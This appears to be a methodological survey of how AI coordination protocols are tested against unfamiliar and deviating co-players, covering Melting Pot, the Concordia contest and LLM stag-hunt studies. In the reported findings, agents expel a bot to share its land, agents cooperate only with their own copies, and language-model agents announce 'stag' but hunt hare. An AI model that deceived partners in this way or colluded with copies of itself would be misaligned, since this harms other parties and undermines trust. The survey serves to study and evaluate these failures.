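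Besides the lack of practice against defectors, Leibo and colleagues point to a difficulty with training agents on the group's average reward. An agent gets the same reward whether it or a teammate did the work, so it has only a weak signal about which of its own actions helped and may learn to do very little.

How Melting Pot defines success also matters. One scenario places a single focal agent among seven unconditional cooperators, with the stated objective of exploiting them. With A3C, the self-interested agents scored 30.9 and the group-reward agents 5.7. Part of that gap comes from the group-reward agents not exploiting their partners, which few people would call a defect in a coordination protocol. But this cannot explain the whole gap. Defecting against a cooperator yields 4 per encounter and cooperating yields 3, so the group-reward agents must also have had far fewer encounters.

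Leibo and colleagues found that, in scenarios where the focal agents were not the majority and the game was not purely competitive, bots earned more on average when playing with group-reward agents. The focal score does not include this benefit.

### What version 2.0 changed

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the collection to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. It also added roles, so players in the same game can see different things and take different actions. Roles make the method usable for protocols between parties in different positions, such as buyers and sellers, where a follower of the protocol may cope well with strangers in one role and badly in the other.

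Melting Pot 2.0 trained each method three times on every substrate instead of once, and rewrote some of the scenarios. In Clean Up, a bot that used to join in when one other player cleaned now joins only when two do, and another type of bot requires three. A 2021 score on a rewritten scenario is therefore not comparable with a later score on its replacement, and anyone reporting a result should name the version.

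The new experiments also weaken some of the earlier conclusions. In 2021, V-MPO did best on average and A3C did worst, but this time A3C (now called ACB) came first. Agapiou and colleagues suspect this is because ACB had gained a component for rescaling rewards, which V-MPO had from the start. If so, the original ranking reflected this component more than the algorithms themselves.

Group-reward agents again did worse overall, but they did best in Clean Up and two versions of Commons Harvest. They also did best in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where they had looked fragile the year before. The scenarios, the algorithms and the number of runs had all changed, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible. The 2021 finding is a good reason to test cooperative agents with unfamiliar co-players, but it does not reliably predict how a particular protocol will perform.

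### The Melting Pot Contest

Competition is a harder test of the focal score, because entrants are trying to maximise it. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition in 2023 that attracted more than 100 teams. The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's own goals in ways that also promote everyone's welfare. They ranked entries by focal per-capita return alone, and relied on choosing scenarios in which an agent could do both.

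The contest used four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, and Territory: Rooms, where nine players claim resources and can permanently remove one another. In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents for 22 public scenarios and could read the bots' code. The organisers then created 51 secret scenarios. For ten days, 23 teams received scores on 12 of these and could revise their agents. In the final phase, each team chose up to three of its existing entries, and the organisers ran them on all 51 scenarios for up to 80 games each.

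Eight of the 23 teams beat the best earlier baseline. The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training its agents. The rules included ways to tell focal players from bots, stay out of the line of fire and find the shortest route. The team watched where the rules failed and adjusted them, which was feasible because the games are fairly easy for a person to understand.

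The organisers then found that teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low ones, and that this problem was worst among entries with hand-written rules. In one recording, two focal agents remove the only bot from the game and then share its territory. The two top teams also ranked highest because they did well in a few substrates, and they did very badly in others.

The organisers call removing the bot antisocial, but a closely related Melting Pot scenario from 2021 encouraged similar behaviour. In that scenario, a single bot runs around claiming as much land as it can, though it seldom attacks. According to the published description, the right response is often to remove the bot early so that the residents can divide the land fairly among themselves. Before using such a scenario, a tester should decide whether the protocol permits its followers to expel an outsider, and for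 what reasons.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a successor contest for language-model agents that also emphasizes unfamiliar partners.

### Whether the high scorers cooperated

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, looked for cooperation in the contest results. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios with the demands it made, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands after removing duplicate labels and any demand that wasn't associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder.

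For each entry, they estimated an ability θ_j for every demand j, and a base chance ρ, which describes how well the entry does when a demand is absent. The model multiplies seven factors to predict the entry's score on a scale from 0 to 1:

Λ = Π_j λ_j, where λ_j = θ_j if the scenario makes demand j, and λ_j = ρ if it does not.

Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.5 for reciprocity. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its predicted score is 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the predicted score is 0.95⁶ × 0.5 ≈ 0.37. The method finds the values that best fit the observed scores from thousands of games.

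The higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, so they did especially well in scenarios that did not make these demands. Some also had higher estimates for certain cooperative abilities, but several lower-scoring entries surpassed some of the leaders in reciprocity and following conventions. The entries hardly differed in forgiveness or teaching. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought little benefit. This seems true of some trained entries as well as the hand-written winner.

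The estimates measure abilities only indirectly. An entry's "reciprocity" is a high focal score in scenarios with that label, so an agent could earn it without reciprocating, perhaps even by removing the bots. Some demands appear in only a few scenarios, so estimates of the corresponding abilities are uncertain. The model also does not separate the effect of a demand from the effect of the substrate.

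The test of the model's predictions was also fairly easy. Tešić and colleagues divided each leading entry's results into 816 blocks of five games, 16 per scenario, and fitted the model to 653 of them. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have supplied blocks for both fitting and testing. Accurate predictions for familiar scenarios do not show that the profile would hold in new ones.

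The bots' low returns are stronger evidence, because they show what happened to the other players. The two analyses agree, and neither supports treating a team's rank as a measure of cooperation.

### Bots that are too much alike

A large set of scenarios can still contain few kinds of behaviour. The bots in the original Clean Up scenarios were altruists, free riders, turn-takers or players that cleaned when others did. None specialised in attacking players, so a population that could not handle an attack could have done well in every scenario. The contest organisers suspected afterwards that their secret scenarios had resembled the public ones more than they intended.

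Developers should hold back whole kinds of behaviour from training, as well as individual bots. If they have trained with free riders, a new free rider with a different random seed is a weak test, but a turn-taker with an unfamiliar rhythm may be a strong one. Testers can also train bots with different algorithms and rewards, and add the scripted deviators and trained adversaries that have already caused problems.

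Evaluators should report a result for each kind of bot and state the lowest plainly, because the overall average depends on how many scenarios of each kind the designer happened to write. Ranking teams by substrate, as the contest organisers recommend in hindsight, keeps a team from winning on the strength of one or two games. In games with a shared payoff, an unfamiliar partner's habits matter more than its goals, which raises further questions about how to choose partners.

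### Scenarios that stop being secret

Melting Pot is open source, so anyone can download its bots and train against them, though the rules forbid it. Even a developer who follows the rules but tests repeatedly on the same scenarios will tend to keep changes that happen to suit those scenarios. If 20 versions of an agent are equally good and their measured scores differ only through noise, the highest score will on average be almost 1.9 standard errors too high.

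In the contest, 12 of the 51 final scenarios were also the practice scenarios. Teams could revise their agents in response to the practice scores and then choose which entries to submit, so the final ranking was not based entirely on unseen scenarios.

A better arrangement is to develop the protocol with the published bots and base the final claim on a private set. Whoever holds the private set should run it once per version of the protocol, return as little detail as possible, and replace any scenario whose results have influenced the design. If reuse is unavoidable, reporting old and new scenarios separately will help reveal overfitting. In the contest, this would have meant comparing each team's average on the 12 practice scenarios with its average on the other 39.

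### Full marks against a weak baseline

Rewards differ greatly between games, so researchers rescale them before averaging:

score = (return − worst return) / (best return − worst return).

The best and worst returns come from whichever agents were in the comparison. The worst is usually from an agent that acts at random and the best from an exploiter trained directly on the scenario, but either can be a poor benchmark. In Clean Up with three free riders, the 2021 exploiters were selfish and collected nothing. The group-reward agents therefore had the best return, 28.4, and received a score of 1 even though they performed 85% below their own training level.

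Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which an exploiter did no better than random behaviour. In a game called Coins, by contrast, the random agent did so badly that every trained method looked successful, although none had learned to cooperate. In some cooking scenarios, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of competent bots, while the trained agents obstructed them.

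A tester should publish the unscaled returns next to the scores and say which agents set the two ends of the scale. For games that require cooperation, Leibo and colleagues suggest training exploiters that share rewards among themselves. A second training algorithm can also help. In a repeated rock-paper-scissors game, Agapiou and colleagues replaced a failed exploiter with one trained by another method, and the new one did very well. For a protocol, a central allocator or the payoff under full compliance often gives a more meaningful upper end of the scale.

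### Harm that the focal score leaves out

The remedy for hidden harm is to measure the bots' returns as well, and to report them separately from the focal returns.

A tester can compare the bots' average with what they would collect if the focal seats also held bots of the same kind. When two bots with the reversed roster sit in seats 1 and 2 among four followers of the ordinary one, they collect nothing, but they would collect 10 each if every seat held a bot like them. The focal score of 5 measures only the followers' half of the damage. This comparison is misleading for free riders, because a group made up entirely of free riders produces no apples, so they would do better in almost any other group. In that case, a tester can instead compare the protocol's followers with another focal population.

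Leibo and colleagues also measure how evenly the bots' rewards are spread. For n bots with rewards r_i, counting negative rewards as zero, they calculate

Q = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |r_i − r_j|) / (2n Σ_i r_i).

Q is 1 when all the bots receive the same amount and falls to 1/n when one of them receives everything. If two players following the ordinary roster take seats 1 and 2 alongside four bots following the reversed roster, two of the bots collect 10 units each and the other two collect none. The sum of the differences is 80, so Q = 1 − 80/160 = 0.5. Half of the bots got nothing, which can't be seen from their average of 5.

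Leibo and colleagues left resident mode out of their analysis of these measures because it includes too few bots for reliable averages. But resident mode is where a majority can most easily gang up on a stranger, as the two agents did in the contest recording. A tester can get enough data by running more games, and should count how often the followers expel an outsider that has broken no rules.

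## Testing with unfamiliar partners who share the goal

When all players receive the same payoff, nobody gains by cheating, but two competent players can still fail together because their habits clash. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. They trained several agents separately and compared what each did when holding an onion in one corner of a ring-shaped kitchen. Some tended to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. Either direction works if both cooks use it, but cooks going opposite ways block each other.

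### The cross-play matrix

To find clashing conventions, a tester repeats the training several times, pairs the agent from each run with the agent from every other run, and records the scores in a grid called a cross-play matrix. Suppose the agents from runs 1 and 2 learn convention A and the agent from run 3 learns convention B. Pairs with the same convention might score 20, and mismatched pairs 2.

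| | Partner from run 1 | Partner from run 2 | Partner from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from run 1 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Agent from run 2 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Agent from run 3 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The diagonal contains the self-play scores, which average 20. The other six cells contain the cross-play scores, which average

(20 + 2 + 20 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 6 = 8.

The worst pair scores 2. A developer who looked only at self-play would think all three agents were perfect. The average of 8 is a useful warning, but no pair scores near 8.

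The grid also helps the tester distinguish an incompetent agent from one that uses a different convention. Run 3 scores 20 with a copy of itself, so its low scores with other runs don't mean it can't do the task. The tester can watch a mismatched pair to find out which detail the protocol left unspecified.

The cross-play average depends on how many runs learn each convention. If nine of ten runs learn A and one learns B, 36 of the 45 pairs match and the average is 16.4. If five learn each, only 20 pairs match and the average is 10. The two conventions are equally incompatible in both cases, so a tester should report the worst pair and the groups of compatible runs as well as the average.

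With too few runs, cross-play can miss the problem completely. If each run is equally likely to learn A or B, three runs will all agree a quarter of the time. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained five sets of four self-play agents on a task where pairs had to meet at any one of four equally good landmarks. In one set, all four agents settled on the western landmark, so cross-play within that set would have revealed no conflict.

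Teiletche and colleagues blame self-play's tendency to collapse into a few conventions, because a set of four agents covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks on average. But four agents that each picked a landmark at random would cover an average of 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) ≈ 2.7, so chance alone could explain this result.

### Overcooked, Hanabi and Other-Play

Two earlier papers established much of this kind of testing. One of them, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), used Overcooked to study how trained agents work with people. Researchers still use its kitchen layouts and recordings of human play.

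*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards in the right order using a limited number of hints. Players who practise together can give a hint an extra meaning. One pair may use a hint about a card's colour to mean "play this card", and another to mean "keep this card". If players from the two pairs then play together, a legal, truthful hint can still lead to a mistake.

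Other-Play is a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions of this kind. Suppose two players each choose one of five doors and score only if they choose the same one. Four doors look identical and are worth 10 points each, while the fifth is marked and worth 9. Agents that train together will settle on one of the identical doors. With a partner from another training run, they will match about one time in four and average 2.5 points.

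Other-Play shuffles the labels of the identical doors between the two players during training. Choosing any of those doors then averages at most 2.5, so the agents learn to choose the marked door. Agents from separate runs learn the same choice, so they score 9 when paired. The method requires knowing which options are interchangeable, and this is much easier to specify for doors or card colours than for ways of sharing a kitchen.

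### Other runs and other methods

Recent studies have used five kinds of test partner: agents from other runs of the same training method, agents from other methods, agents with preferences set by hand, imitations of human players, and people. The first kind is the easiest to obtain, since the developer only has to repeat the training with a new random seed.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used ten runs of each method. In one task, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to cover four goals. The group earns 10 points per step when all four goals are covered and 1 point when only one is, for up to 100 steps. Agents trained by plain self-play scored 990 with their own training partners and 77 with agents from other runs. A single agent standing on one goal for 80 of the 100 steps would have earned more than that. Four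 agents can divide four goals in 4! = 24 ways, so separate runs will rarely learn the same division.

Kang and colleagues' own method exposes an agent to more of these possibilities. It trains partners that are penalised for approaching certain game states, such as a particular position in a corridor, so they have to find another way to do the task. The main agent then practises with these partners and with copies of itself. It scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play.

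Some tasks cannot reveal a clash of conventions. In one Overcooked kitchen, plain self-play agents scored 500 with their training partners and 499 with strangers. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 287 and 41. Before using a task to test a protocol, a tester can run plain self-play agents on it. If they score as well with strangers as with their training partners, a good result for the protocol on that task is only weak evidence that it helps agents work with unfamiliar partners.

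Kang and colleagues also report the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but a small gap can make a poor method look good. In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, one rival method scored 87 in self-play and 83 in cross-play, a gap of only 4. State blocking scored 246 in self-play and 168 in cross-play, a gap of 78, but its agents scored about twice as high with strangers as the rival's did.

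Separately trained agents of one method still have a lot in common, including the network design, the rewards and any bias in how the method explores. Kang and colleagues therefore paired agents from six different methods with one another. Most of the earlier methods did substantially worse with partners from other methods than with separately trained partners of their own kind. State-blocking agents did much better in these mixed pairings. Pairing one with another method's agent often worked better than pairing two separately trained agents of that other method. The mixed pairings are the more relevant evidence for a protocol that outsiders will use.

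### Picking twelve partners with different preferences

Training may not produce the habits a tester wants to study, so the tester may prefer to design the partners. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, did this for kitchens where each cook sees only the nearby squares. They gave partners extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs. For example, a partner might earn a bonus for washing plates and lose points for delivering dishes.

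In Burrito, a cooking game, they sorted nine jobs into three groups of three. Each job in a group could carry a bonus or a penalty, so each group had 2³ = 8 combinations, for a total of 24 candidates. For Overcooked, they drew 60 candidates, each with at most three preferences.

Many of these candidates might behave alike, so Yang and colleagues used a procedure from the ZSC-Eval evaluation toolkit to select 12 varied ones. For each candidate, they trained a best response, which is an agent that learns to work as well as possible with that candidate. They then had each pair play five times, counted how often the best response did each job, and scaled the counts so that the highest for each job was 1. Measuring the best response makes sense because two partners can move very differently yet need the same help.

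If φ_i is the list of counts for candidate i, the similarity of candidates i and j is

K_ij = φ_i · φ_j,

and the procedure chooses the set S of 12 candidates with the largest value of log det K_S, where K_S contains the similarities within the set. For two candidates, the determinant is

det K_S = (φ_1 · φ_1)(φ_2 · φ_2) − (φ_1 · φ_2)².

The determinant is close to zero when the two lists are nearly proportional. Suppose the best responses to candidates X, Y and Z have chopping and washing-up counts of (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1). The determinant is 0.01 for X and Y, 0.81 for Y and Z, and 1 for X and Z. The procedure would therefore choose X and Z, whose partners have to do completely different jobs.

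This selection removes near-duplicates, but it cannot add a behaviour missing from the designers' list of preferences. The determinant also grows with the size of the counts, so the procedure tends to favour candidates whose best response produces high counts. It does not account for how common or realistic a partner is.

Yang and colleagues tested each agent for ten games with every chosen partner and swapped starting positions halfway, because an agent may cope in one position but not the other. Their method trains an agent to estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. Across all 12 partners, this agent averaged 249.0 in the most open Burrito kitchen, compared with 165.5 for the next best method. In a kitchen that forces the cooks to work in separate areas, it averaged 25.4 and the next best 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

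### When the partner already does your job

Teiletche and colleagues wrote four test partners by hand for each of four games and report results for each partner separately. In Overcooked, each partner insists on doing part of the work and leaves the rest to the tested agent.

Their own method, PopGen, uses a language model to describe different ways of playing and write a program for each. An agent then trains with those programs as partners. The table shows the average team reward for this agent, an agent trained with four self-play partners, and an agent trained by an earlier method called CoMeDi.

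| What the test partner does | PopGen | Self-play partners | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads the pot and starts it, but never serves | 341 | 242 | 81 |
| Only loads the pot | 36 | 12 | 11 |
| Only fetches dishes and serves soup | 53 | 0 | 141 |
| Waits for the soup to cook, then serves it | 53 | 0 | 112 |

The agent trained with self-play partners averages about 63, and almost all of that comes from one test partner. Its training partners had mostly carried onions to the pot, so it had learned to handle dishes and soup. When a test partner loaded the pot and started it, the agent served 5.6 soups per game. When the test partner did the agent's usual job of serving, the agent never put an onion in the pot and hardly touched a dish.

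With the partner that only loaded the pot, the same agent picked up a dish about 22 times per game but never served anything, because nobody had started the pot. The agent could have started it but had not learned to.

The PopGen agent switched jobs more readily. It served 8.1 soups per game when its partner prepared them, and loaded about 5 onions per game when its partner served. But it also usually failed to start the pot when its partner only loaded the pot. CoMeDi did better than PopGen with both partners that served.

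For each training run, Teiletche and colleagues also recorded the score with the worst of the four partners. In Overcooked, this score averaged 31.2 for PopGen and 11.2 for CoMeDi. PopGen's five runs varied so much that the standard error of its average is about 20, as large as the difference between the methods. PopGen's advantage is clearer in average reward, where it scored highest with 14 of the 16 partners across the four games.

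Two features of the comparison favour PopGen. First, its training partners and the test partners were all programs written to play particular roles. The researchers hid the test roles from the language model, but the other methods had trained with neural networks and had never encountered partners of this type. Second, the self-play partners performed the task poorly. Serving soup made up 0% of their recorded actions, to the nearest percentage point, in all 20 of their training runs. An agent trained with them may have failed with unfamiliar partners partly because its training partners could not finish the task.

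The choice of test partner can change what a tester concludes about a method. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with self-play partners saved at early, middle and late stages of their training. In Kang and colleagues' Counter Circuit tests, it raised the score with agents from other training runs from 32 to 107. In Teiletche and colleagues' tests, agents trained this way scored zero with both partners that served. The two studies used different kitchens, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a tester who saw only the first result would have missed the possibility of total failure.

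### Imitations of people, and people themselves

If a protocol's followers will work with people, the test should eventually include people. Many researchers begin with models that imitate people, which are cheaper and can play any number of games. They make these models by behaviour cloning, which means training a network on recordings of human play to predict what the player did next.

An agent can do well with an imitation simply because it trained with one based on the same recordings. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by splitting each kitchen's recordings, with about 70% available for training and 30% reserved for a separate test imitation. The test portion contained only three to five games per kitchen, so it represented very few styles of play. The imitations were small networks without memory, so they could not adapt to an agent during a game as a person would.

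Three of the studies recruited people:

| Study | Participants | What each person did |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | Played seven methods in five Overcooked kitchens |
| Yang and colleagues | 66 | Played three methods in Burrito |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Played six methods in one of two Overcooked kitchens |

Kang and colleagues hid which method each partner used and balanced the order of play, so participants' expectations and growing skill should not have favoured any method. State blocking came first in all five kitchens, with both the imitations and the people. Scores were generally lower with people than when agents played each other, which the researchers attribute to participants' varying experience with the game.

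Zhang and colleagues randomised the order and drew each partner from eight training runs, so that no method could win through one lucky run. When paired with people, their agents scored significantly higher than agents from the other five methods. Participants also found Zhang's agents more adaptable and less frustrating, and said they got in the way less.

Ratings like these matter because a rigid agent can still score well with a person who adapts to it. If the agent always goes clockwise, for example, the person may notice and go clockwise too. Kang and colleagues counted collisions per delivered soup, a more direct measure of how well the players kept out of each other's way. Tests with partners that cannot adapt are also useful, since the agent then has to make all the adjustments.

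In each of the four studies, the researchers' new method performed best overall, but no study tested a new method from any of the others. The results therefore do not show which of the four methods works best.

### A new partner in a new place

In most of these tests, the agent had already practised in the kitchen where it met its new partner. Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when the partner and the environment are both new. They used a simple task in which two agents have to reach one of two goals and stay there together, and tested every combination of familiar and unfamiliar partners and goal positions.

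All the methods did well when both the partner and the goal positions were familiar. Agents trained with fixed goal positions failed when the goals moved, even with a familiar partner. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions handled new positions well but did worse with new partners. When both the partner and the positions were new, these agents scored only about half as much as agents trained with many partners and many positions.

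A tester who changes only the partner can miss this kind of failure, and one who changes both at once cannot tell which caused it. Testing all four combinations avoids both problems. For a protocol, this would mean testing followers with familiar and unfamiliar co-players, both on the roster they practised and on one with different slots or more agents.

### Why success with these partners does not rule out cheating

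When every player receives the same payoff, no partner can profit at the tested agent's expense, so adding more partners to such a test won't show how the agent responds to a partner who does.

Some training methods also deliberately exclude partners that cause harm. CoMeDi trains each new partner to work well with itself and badly with earlier partners, so that it learns a different convention. A partner could meet this aim by recognising an unfamiliar player and ruining the game. Teiletche and colleagues explain that, to prevent this, CoMeDi starts some games with an earlier partner in one seat, then has the new partner take over both seats and rewards it for doing well from there. Training with these partners is sensible preparation for well-meaning strangers, but it leaves out the sort of behaviour a saboteur would show.

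An agent that adapts well to strangers may be easier to exploit. Suppose two players earn 20 points in total when they follow the same convention. Convention A gives 12 to the first player and 8 to the second, and convention B reverses the shares. The protocol is to alternate between the two conventions, so each player averages 10. If the players follow different conventions, each earns 1 point.

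An agent that has learned to adopt whatever convention its partner uses will score 20 with every partner in a cross-play matrix of total payoffs. If the second player breaks the rule and plays B every time, the adaptable agent goes along, because 8 points are better than 1. The rule-breaker then averages 12, a deviation gain of 2, while the adaptable agent averages 8. Their total is still 20, so the matrix does not show that the rule was broken.

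A tester can make this visible by recording each player's payoff in every cell and giving deviators their own rows and columns. Averaging deviators' results with those of other partners would hide it again. Yang and colleagues included a bot designed to defect in their test on a Melting Pot mining game, but they reported a single mean across its games and those of a cooperative bot and a mixed one.

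## Running the tests on language-model agents

The designer of a language-model agent usually writes the protocol's rules into the prompt, together with the task and a record of earlier rounds, and the model replies with a message or an action. A tester can still swap in deviators and compare payoffs, but the wording of the prompt also affects the result.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's answer. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, asked several models whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. For one ambiguous alert, swapping the order of the two options raised the probability of dismissal from 0 to 0.92 for Gemma 3, a small model from Google. A good result with a single prompt may depend on such a detail, so a tester should repeat the test with the options reordered and the rules rephrased.

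The deviators in the Diplomacy experiments could break an agreement but could not argue that breaking it was right. A language-model deviator can, and the other agents read its arguments in the same prompt as the rules. Testers therefore need deviators that argue as well as ones that only act.

Testers also cannot easily guarantee that a language-model agent has never encountered its co-players or the test. The developer of a reinforcement-learning agent knows every co-player it trained with. A language model learns from a vast amount of text, which very likely includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and may include the test itself if somebody has published it. Two agents with different instructions may also run on the same model, in which case they are not entirely unfamiliar to each other.

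### The Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest of 2024 applied Melting Pot's approach to language models. The organisers describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (December 2025). Concordia is software for simulating social situations in text. Agents write what they want to do in ordinary sentences, and a Game Master, also run by a language model, decides what happens.

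The contest had five substrates. In Pub Coordination, friends with different tastes try to choose the same pub, but some pubs close unexpectedly. In Haggling, merchants negotiate the price of fruit. In Labor Collective Action, a strike raises everyone's wages if enough workers join, but each worker loses pay by striking. In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep the support of their own villagers. In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

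Entrants wrote the code around the model, such as its memory, instructions and any calculations. Everyone used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that teams could not win by paying for a better one. After two months of development on public scenarios, 25 teams submitted final agents. The organisers ran these on 14 held-out scenarios with new settings and background players, some in resident mode and some in visitor mode.

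The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. This scale avoids the weak baselines that distorted some Melting Pot scores, because its ends do not depend on which agents took part. Results varied widely, and the average in one scenario was close to 0.9. Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

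Before the contest, the organisers labelled each substrate with the abilities they thought it required. The labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the expected score. Discouraging antisocial behaviour means recognising uncooperative acts and punishing them appropriately, which any protocol with sanctions relies on. The lowest-scoring entries were weak at this, while the best entries stood out from the baseline mainly in persuasion.

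These estimates are rough because there are only five substrates. Every substrate except Haggling has the persuasion label, so the effect of persuasion is hard to separate from whatever else makes Haggling easier. Only Reality Show and Labor Collective Action have the label for discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development than on the held-out scenarios, which the organisers take as a possible sign of overfitting. Participants also often found that an agent's actions did not match what it had said it would do. In a test of a coordination protocol, such an agent would look like a deviator even though nobody had designed it to be one. A tester can measure how often this happens by first running the compliant agents alone and comparing their announcements with their actions.

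### When the leaders play one another

The organisers first ranked the entries by Elo rating, a system from chess that estimates strength from wins and losses. On the usual scale, a player rated d points above its opponent should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their games. The top five entries and the rational agent then met in cross-play, and the organisers calculated new ratings.

| Entry | Elo on the held-out scenarios | Elo in cross-play |
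|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The fourth-place entry, cgcal, won the cross-play, and the first-place entry, megamind, came last. In the first ranking, megamind had led cgcal by only 24 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of games. In cross-play, cgcal led megamind by 128 points, or about 68% of games.

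The ranking on the held-out scenarios also depended on how the organisers combined the results. Under four other methods, cgcal placed anywhere from second to thirteenth. The cross-play ranking was more stable, since three voting methods gave the same top three as Elo. They differed from Elo on last place, ranking megamind fourth and the baseline sixth.

The entrants' own descriptions suggest a reason for the reversal. At each point, megamind picked one of several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, while cgcal looked for common ground with the others while still pursuing its own profit. Countering opponents may work less well when they are also strong, but one tournament among six agents is not enough to establish that.

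Two other entries tried to detect players of their own kind. One cooperated with identical agents, and the other changed strategy depending on whether it found possible allies. They finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, so the idea did not help them much. In resident mode, an agent like this could score well by cooperating only with its own copies. A tester can check for this by comparing how an agent treats copies of itself with how it treats equally cooperative strangers.

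The organisers have since published all the scenarios with their code. A model trained after that may have had them in its training data, so a high score today would be weaker evidence of how it handles new situations. Ideally, the scenarios a tester keeps private should also be newer than the language model's training data.

### One agent that says "stag" and hunts hare

All the contest entries ran on one model. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, put four different models in the same game, a stag hunt played for five rounds. In each round, every agent first broadcasts one word, which commits it to nothing. All four then choose between stag and hare, and agent i receives

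u_i = 10 if all four choose stag,
u_i = 3 if i chooses hare,
u_i = 0 if i chooses stag and anyone else chooses hare.

The deviator is a script that always broadcasts "stag" but hunts hare. The other agents see every earlier message, action and payoff, so they can identify it after the first round. El Mir and colleagues ran 20 trials for each condition.

| Deviators | Rounds in which all four hunted stag | Other agents' choices that were stag | Other agents' average payoff |
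|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 89% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0% | 43% | 1.7 |

The payoff rule makes the fall from 77% to 0% inevitable, because all four agents have to hunt stag and one of them never does. The other three cannot succeed even if they agree with each other, whereas four generals can agree on an order despite one traitor.

The informative result is the drop in the other agents' cooperation from 89% to 50%. The 50% average understates how far cooperation later fell, because it includes the first round, when nobody had yet seen a betrayal and 98% of their choices were stag. Over the last four rounds, they chose stag about 38% of the time, compared with 87% when there was no deviator.

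The 50% average also combines two very different kinds of behaviour. After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 switched to hare for the rest of the game in every trial in which they were not the deviator. Qwen2.5 did so in 2 of 15 trials and Llama 3.3 in 3 of 13. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 2.42 points per round, and the other two models averaged 0.45. Choosing stag always earns 0 points in these games and choosing hare always earns 3, so these averages imply that Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 chose stag about 19% of the time and the other two about 85%.

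Hunting stag can never succeed against this deviator, so the best response is to hunt hare, and the higher figure should not be treated as better. In the fifth round of one trial, Qwen2.5 wrote that the same player had repeatedly hunted hare, but still chose stag because the messages sounded cooperative. A protocol for this game should state when its followers ought to stop hunting stag, so that a tester can tell whether an agent that continues is following the protocol or making a mistake.

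The deviator hurts itself too. It earns 3 points per round, whereas complying would have earned it about 8, so its deviation gain is about −5. Efficiency falls from 80% to

(3 + 3 × 1.5) / 40 = 19%.

With this deviator present, the other three could have achieved at most 30% efficiency, by all switching to hare. The test therefore measures resistance to sabotage, but it does not show whether agents can withstand a co-player that profits from cheating.

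The same caution applies to a second deviator, which hunted hare only half the time. It averaged 2.64 points and the others 2.37, with margins of error of 0.80 and 0.73, so what El Mir and colleagues describe as an 11% premium could easily be chance. The deviator also earned far less than the 8 points it could have expected by complying.

Five of the six models that El Mir and colleagues tested across different groups date from 2024 and were old by the time the study appeared. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dates from 2026 and switched permanently to hare in all 17 of its trials in a group of four.

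GPT-4o's behaviour depended on its group. In groups of four, the researchers classed it as switching permanently in every trial, though in many of these it had hunted hare from the start. In groups of five and six, which also had a different mix of models, they classed it this way in only 5 of 11 and 5 of 16 trials. A model may therefore respond differently to betrayal in a new group, and results for these models are weak evidence of how newer ones will behave.

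### A change of network or a change of prompt

El Mir and colleagues also ran the game without a deviator but limited which messages each agent could read. In a ring, each agent saw messages from two neighbours. In a star, a central agent saw every message and the others saw only the central agent's. They told some groups about these limits but not others. The table shows how often all four agents hunted stag.

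| Messages each agent could see | Agents told about visibility | Agents not told |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

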